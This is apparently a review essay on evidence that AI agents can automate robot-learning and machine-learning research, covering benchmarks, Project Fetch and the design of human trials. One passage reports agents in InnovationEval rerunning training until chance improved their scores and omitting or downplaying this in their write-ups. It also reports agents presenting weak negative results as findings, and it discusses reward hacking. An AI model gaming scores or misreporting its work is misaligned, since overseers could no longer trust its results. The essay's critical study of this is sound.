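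Jin and colleagues argue that the harness, not the model, currently limits agents in robot-learning research. Their results don't support this well, because the plain agent did almost as well as Nautilus. As evidence, they cite a version of Nautilus without its interface template, which got the evaluation running in only 55% of cases on one pair and cost $75 per trial. But the plain agent got it running every time on the same pair for about $5. Removing the template seems to have broken Nautilus, which doesn't show that an agent needs one. Nautilus's real advantage is that other projects can reuse its wrappers.

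The tests measure whether an agent can connect software, but they provide little evidence of whether it can train a good policy. On a real arm, the VLA π0.5 ran through its Nautilus wrapper without code changes but couldn't complete the pick-and-place task without further training. To add a new robot, people still have to supply joint limits, safe control settings and the meaning of the manufacturer's commands.

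### Project Fetch: a robot dog with and without Claude

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports a one-day experiment from August 2025. Eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The organisers randomly split them into two teams of four, one with Claude and one without. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own control program, and finally tried to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

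In the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming tasks alone. A researcher connected the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone, mean of three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of the 6 it attempted |
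| Time for four tasks that all completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Time with ball detection added | Not completed | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Claude helped people most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude discarded the easiest connection method because it believed incorrect information online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Without the hint, the gap between the teams would probably have been larger. Once connected to the camera, the team without Claude was faster at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude produced a more convenient program with live video, but also spent time on side projects.

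Neither the human teams nor Opus 4.7 completed the autonomous fetch. Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but with poor control. A researcher with more robotics experience than the teams managed to program the fetch.

Each condition had only one team, so nobody can separate Claude's effect from differences between the teams. The participants also used Claude every day at work. Anthropic, which was testing its own product, notes that the gap would probably be smaller for people less used to AI, because they would need time to learn the tool and would miss it less when working without it.

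The second phase compares a newer model with novices who were new to the robot. The organisers already knew where the earlier teams had got stuck. Ilie and colleagues note that none of the tasks involved writing a low-level control policy, so the newer model's roughly 19-fold speed advantage over the team with Claude does not apply to policy training.

In a separate Anthropic study, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), models did train policies. Each model had four hours, a GPU and control over the reward, training environment and network. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies for legged robots. On simpler tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller. The study had no human teams for comparison.

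### Help for people is different from feedback for a model

Project Fetch's first phase and RoboCoach-Bench both compare work with and without something, but they remove different things.

| Study | First condition | Second condition | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Fetch, first phase | People alone | People with Claude | Help to people |
| Project Fetch, second phase | People, with or without Claude | A newer Claude model alone | How the model compares with those people |
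| RoboCoach-Bench | Model in one shot | Same model in a closed loop | Value of feedback and further attempts to the model |
| Nautilus | Plain coding agent | Same model with Nautilus | Value of the harness |

A model can improve a lot with feedback and still not help an engineer much. Removing the feedback loop shows how badly the model performs under a restriction that no working engineer faces.

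A chatbot that can't run code may still save an engineer hours, because the engineer can run the code and paste the errors back. An agent's gain from the closed loop therefore can't be used to estimate how many hours it would save.

### Experienced engineers did worse with an agent

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) studied four engineers with at least seven years of experience at AKE Technologies, a company that programs industrial robots. On two days eight weeks apart, the engineers did tasks such as extending a program, finding errors and reversing a movement. Each engineer worked with an AI agent for half of each day and without it for the other half, and swapped the halves on the second day. One engineer missed the second day.

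Engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. Three engineers did all six types of task both ways, which gives 18 pairs. In nine pairs the engineer finished only without the agent, and in no pair did the engineer finish only with it. Engineers did about as well with the agent as without it on just one type of task, writing many nearly identical movement routines.

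The agent was weaker than most in this literature. Customer data had to stay in the building, so the agent used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, on a local server. It could read code but couldn't see the simulated robot. The engineers asked it to make every change, even adding a comma, and it often rewrote whole modules, losing earlier correct work.

The result differs sharply from Project Fetch's, but the studies also differ in almost every other way. In Project Fetch, novices who used AI every day gained from a strong model on an unfamiliar robot, while the experts in this study, most of whom used AI less often, took longer with a weaker model on work they knew well. Neither study involved training robot policies or was large enough to show which of these differences matters most.

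### What a randomised trial with robotics engineers would need

A useful trial would recruit engineers who train robot policies for a living and give them several weeks to get used to the agent. Fares and Herbold found that their engineers' problems with the terminal had disappeared by the second day, so a trial on the first day would partly measure unfamiliarity. The agent should be a current model that can see the simulator, and its configuration should stay fixed. Fares and Herbold changed the configuration between the two days, so they can't separate its effect from the effect of practice.

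Each engineer would do some tasks alone and some with the agent, in random order. Engineers can't approach the same task fresh a second time, so the trial would need pairs of similar tasks, with random assignment of which task in each pair is done with the agent. The agent would also do each task alone several times. All three setups would need the matched conditions proposed earlier for benchmarks. Otherwise, the results might reflect differences in waiting time for a GPU. Comsysto Reply's team, for example, had to wait for its shared machine.

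The best main outcome would be the policy's success rate on hidden episodes at the deadline. A verifier can measure this without knowing who wrote the code, whereas AKE's team lead knew which solutions came from the agent when he rated them. Unlike completion time, the success rate also gives unfinished projects a score. Fares and Herbold couldn't tell how long the unfinished tasks in their study would have taken.

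The trial should record working time separately from elapsed time, since an engineer can do other things during a six-hour training run. It should also log every hint a person gives the agent and every correction they make to its work. The tasks need to be long enough that pursuing a wrong direction wastes a lot of time, which probably means days. Fu and colleagues report that their human experts needed a few hours even for simple pick-and-place programs.

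The number of engineers depends on how much time the agent saves. Suppose working without the agent takes $r$ times as long as working with it, and the logarithm of this ratio varies between engineers with a standard deviation $\sigma$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the trial needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

engineers, each of whom works both ways. If $\sigma$ is 0.6, which means the ratio typically varies by a factor of about 1.8, the formula gives 6 engineers to detect a halving of working time, 35 for a saving of a quarter and about 255 for a saving of a tenth. (For the smallest trials, a few more would be safer.) The value of $\sigma$ is a guess, so a pilot study would have to measure it first. Giving each engineer more pairs of tasks would reduce $\sigma$, and with it the number of engineers the trial has to recruit.

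## What robot-training results add to the evidence on automated machine-learning engineering

Researchers have been testing agents on machine-learning work for longer outside robotics than within it, and one of the non-robotics benchmarks includes results from timed human experts, which robot benchmarks lack.

### Human entrants and timed experts

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, separate tests that a program can score from tests that need human judgement. Most well-known benchmarks are scored by a program. In MLE-bench, agents enter 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and a program compares their results with the human leaderboards. In PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark that resembles nanoVLA, the agent has a fixed time to train small language models further, and a verifier then measures how well they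 answer questions. In PaperBench, agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from 2024. According to Snorkel AI's *PaperBench* (2026), they get only the paper and have to write the code and run the experiments.

A Kaggle leaderboard is a better human baseline than the code shipped with a simulator, because Kaggle entrants were trying to win. But the entrants didn't work under the agent's deadline or on its hardware.

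*RE-Bench* comes closer to a matched baseline. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at its seven research-engineering problems. Of those attempts, 82% scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

Nearly one in five expert attempts scored nothing, so a baseline from a single engineer per task would be very noisy. The reference solutions were also hard to beat, and three quarters of the expert attempts fell short of them. In RoboCoach-Bench, by contrast, six of seven language models needed only a single edit to beat the reference for standing a peg upright.

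Copying this design would take fairly little expert time for some robot benchmarks. RE-Bench has about ten expert attempts per problem. Ten attempts on each of nanoVLA's four tracks, at four hours each, would take 160 hours, or about a month of one engineer's time.

### Beating a score with known methods, and with new ones

METR, a non-profit, evaluates AI models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured as the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

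Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents can do badly even when a program can check the answer. They did in two other studies from 2026, although both gave them an automatic score, so the success in these results doesn't extend to every task that a program can check.

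*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) builds its tasks from five papers that conferences highlighted in 2025. It keeps each paper's data, evaluation scripts and baseline methods but removes the paper's proposed method. The agent has to beat the baselines with its own method, using one GPU for up to 24 hours, and can run the grader at any time.

An agent based on GPT-5 beat the baselines in one of 15 runs (95% interval for the success rate about 1% to 30%). It completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, which usually apply the same method to different datasets or settings. Progress levelled off after about nine hours. The agents tended to be overconfident in weak hypotheses and managed parallel experiments badly. The one successful run also beat the human researchers' own method, on a problem about explaining predictions from time series.

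Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were tested on both ResearchGym and RoboCoach-Bench. On RoboCoach-Bench, they beat the platform references by an average of 18 and 17 points, respectively. On ResearchGym, they were about as unreliable as GPT-5. The harnesses and budgets differed, but the difference in targets probably explains more of the gap in results. A platform reference is one configuration of a known algorithm, and an agent can often improve it with other known techniques. A research team had needed a new method to beat the ResearchGym baselines.

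The research group Epoch AI gave its agents far more computing power. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the group's InnovationEval test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique for training language models further. The test compared their results with those of SDPO, a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method also slowed training. At equal training time, and without changes outside the task, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

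Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they didn't match its result either. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several experiments went badly. Some of the difficulty must therefore lie in making the idea work, even for a model that already knows it.

InnovationEval and ResearchGym suggest that agents need more than an automatic score to do well, and that they do much better when they can reach the target with known techniques. However, InnovationEval covers only one paper, and ResearchGym's models are from 2025.

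Robot benchmarks mainly add evidence about targets that known techniques can reach. The results from RoboCoach-Bench and nanoVLA indicate that much of agents' skill at coding and Kaggle problems carries over to training robot policies, at least in simulation. There was reason to doubt this, because a falling loss proves little about a robot policy. Neither benchmark requires a new method, so a high score on either is weak evidence that an agent can invent one. InnovationEval's agents had 750 times the four GPU-hours that an agent gets on a nanoVLA track, so a larger budget alone may not be enough for an agent to invent a method.

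### Two open research questions

In their own August 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions instead of a score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS and not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and GPU credits for experiments. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

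Both papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their early ideas were close to those of the human authors. However, the agents tested these ideas on small datasets that they had hand-picked or generated, and presented the negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credits left. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to the paper without changing the design.

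The reviewers may have been too harsh, because they had spent months on their own answers and knew that an agent had written the papers. Two papers are also a tiny sample. The harness probably didn't cause the mistakes, because GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex made nearly all the same ones on one of the questions. Both models already have stronger successors, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models.

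### RoboCoach's claim to Level 2

Lei and colleagues propose a scale for how much of robot development an agent has taken over:

| Level | What the agent develops |
|---|---|
| 1 | One part of a fixed training pipeline, such as the reward |
| 2 | One policy for a fixed task with a fixed evaluation |
| 3 | Foundation models for many robots and tasks, in more open environments |
| 4 | General robot systems, including their deployment and maintenance in the open world |

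They put Eureka and similar systems at Level 1 and RoboCoach at Level 2, and claim no higher level. Level 2 seems fair for the RoboTwin tasks, where the agent can edit most of the training code. The cube-pushing task is closer to Level 1, because its instructions ask only for a reward function, although the agent may also edit the training script. nanoVLA is more clearly Level 2, because the agent starts with no policy or training code.

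The scale measures how much of the work the agent does, but not how original the work has to be. ResearchGym's reinforcement-learning task also has a fixed goal and evaluation, so it would count as roughly Level 2, yet it is probably much harder than improving a platform reference. Level 2 can therefore include both tasks that agents now do routinely and tasks at which they rarely succeed.

Lei and colleagues also argue that RoboCoach does more than hyperparameter search, in which a program tries out values for a fixed list of settings. They cite the breadth of the edits in the published log. It contains 14 changes over five rounds:

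| Kind of change | Number | Could an ordinary tuning program make it? |
|---|---|---|
| New values for existing settings | 4 | Yes |
| Standard options for memory, precision and stability | 3 | Yes, if someone first added a switch for each |
| New processing of the training data | 2 | Only the strength, if someone first wrote the code |
| Repairs and file handling | 5 | No |

Ten of the 14 changes required new code, so the claim is correct. But the five changes that a tuning program would be least able to make mostly kept the run working, and at least two of them fixed problems the agent had caused. The changes most likely to affect the robot's behaviour were different settings and standard techniques. One edit may have had no effect, because it switches on a memory-saving method only if the network has a function with a particular name, and otherwise skips it without an error.

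Even when an agent edits many parts of the training code, the breadth of its edits may not be why the policy improved. A direct test would give a tuning program the same starting code and GPU time as the agent, then compare the two resulting policies on new episodes. Lei and colleagues compared RoboCoach with other agent harnesses but not with a tuning program.

Their argument is stronger for reward design, even though they place it at Level 1. A reward function is a program, so an agent can add a missing stage to it, which a search over a fixed list of settings cannot do.

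### The case that the routine cycle is automatable

Lei and colleagues think agents can take over researchers' routine cycle of writing code, training a policy, studying the failures and revising. A good deal of evidence supports them. Models already compete with skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and even the agents that failed at open-ended research did their own engineering.

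One objection to the RoboCoach results was that the closed loop may only have given the model more tries. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this for agents that write control programs. It compared one long session with the best of three short ones that took the same total time. Averaged over five groups of simulated tasks, the long session scored 2.9 points higher for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.5 to 31.9 points higher for four other models. The gap depended on whether a model usually had its first success before a short session ended. Part of the gap arose because some models often ran out of time before submitting anything, but a long session clearly helped most models more than extra attempts did.

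There is also evidence that AI speeds up research as a whole. METR (2026) had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

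Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if speed doubled, people could still be making the important decisions. Software research also avoids the delays of working with a physical robot arm.

### The case that people still do the important part

The opposing view is that people still choose the problem, write the metric, build the simulator and judge whether a result is new. This is true of the published robotics systems. People wrote the heuristics that HARBOR relied on, and ENPIRE's agents could work alone only after people had built the stations and checked the code that resets and scores each attempt.

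Could agents take over the metric as well? Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had a research agent design benchmarks for other research agents. (They are a different team from HARBOR's.) The agent, based on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, revised each benchmark over ten rounds, and Claude Opus 5 then took the best version:

| Human direction | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
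| None (the agent chose the topic) | 98.0 |
| One sentence, benchmark on judging replies to peer review | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources, same topic | 65.9 |
| One sentence, benchmark on avoiding dead-end ideas | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources, same topic | 84.4 |

A score of 98 means the benchmark is too easy to tell strong agents apart. A low score could mean the tasks are broken, so AI judges also checked each version for validity. Detailed direction from people made the benchmarks harder, and they still passed these checks. Only one run had no direction, and the detailed instructions came with a selection of sources, so it's unclear whether the instructions or the sources helped more.

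The agents' results are also hard to judge. Both main agents in InnovationEval reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

HackBench, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, tests whether research agents can locate reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended task better. They conclude that current agents don't locate it well enough. That's a concern for ResearchGym, where an agent audits the logs and file changes after each run.

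In robot benchmarks, a verifier can retest the submitted policy on new episodes instead of relying on the agent's description of its work. But new episodes don't help if the success test itself is wrong, which is the risk in ENPIRE.

### What divides the two positions

Both sides could accept nearly all of this evidence. They disagree about how much of robot research is work towards a fixed goal and how far the agents' success extends beyond the benchmarks.

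**Fixed or open goals.** Level 2 covers most of the job if laboratories spend most of their time getting policies to work, but only the easier half if the hard part is deciding what to measure. Records of how robotics engineers spend their time would help show which is closer to the truth, but the studies above don't include any.

**Transfer across tasks.** In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), experience from related machine-learning tasks made agents faster but did not reliably improve their final results. The study compared agents that kept their session and files over a series of tasks with agents that started afresh each time. A quarter of the way through the time budget, which was usually 30 minutes, the agents with experience were 24 points ahead on a 100-point scale. At the deadline they were 1.2 points ahead on average, and only two of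 the five models still had a lead.

Wang and colleagues found more lasting gains in robotics, but not for every model. Their agents kept a library of code and notes between tasks. The library added an average of 12 points where a model succeeded in 30% to 80% of episodes without it, 3 points where the model did worse, and 0.9 points where it did better. Routines for grasping and control were useful on new tasks and in a second simulator, while solutions to particular tasks were not. Mistakes also carried over. On the hardest group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47% without a library, 42% with its own and 61% with another model's.

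This matters for Level 3, where an agent would have to develop models that work for many tasks and robots. An agent that solves each task separately, however well, hasn't shown that it can develop such models.

Robot benchmarks probably add most to the general evidence by testing robustness to unseen conditions. In Kaggle competitions, the test data usually resembles the training data. On nanoVLA's robustness track for RoboTwin, hidden changes to the scene cut the success rate by 41 points.

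Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem on physical robots. Agents practised each task until they succeeded ten times in a row or had used up 12 hours, although block stacking had no early stop. The finished programs then did worse on new scenes set up by an operator than they had during practice. In simulation, written programs tolerated hardware faults except those that moved the camera, which a trained VLA could handle. An agent choosing between the two would need some idea of which faults are likely.

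Supporters of automation can reply that robustness is another metric agents can improve once someone has written a test for it. Skeptics can answer that the difficult part is working out which conditions to test, and that people still do this.

**Cost against an engineer's time.** Lei and colleagues write that delegating the cycle to agents would substantially reduce the human work per task, but they didn't measure working hours. The saving depends heavily on how often the agent's result is usable and how long it takes to check. Suppose an engineer would need $h$ hours for a job and earns $w$ per hour. An agent run costs $c$ in model fees, a person spends $k$ hours checking the result, and with probability $q$ the result is usable. If it isn't, the engineer has to do the job after all. The agent then saves money on average if

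$$h > \frac{k + c/w}{q}$$

With a wage of $100 per hour and fees of $76, GPT-6 Astra's average per run in RLE-Bench, the job has to be at least this long:

| Checking | Usable half the time | Usable one time in 15, as in ResearchGym |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours by a person | 5.5 hours | 41 hours |
| Automatic | 1.5 hours | 11 hours |

On a task with a good verifier, an agent that fails half the time is still worth using for a two-hour job. On research where the agent rarely succeeds and people must check the results by hand, it is worth using only if each success replaces about a week of work. The calculation leaves out GPU time, which the engineer would also need, and the wage and the two hours of checking are guesses. To replace those guesses with real numbers, robot benchmarks would have to record how long people spend checking each policy.
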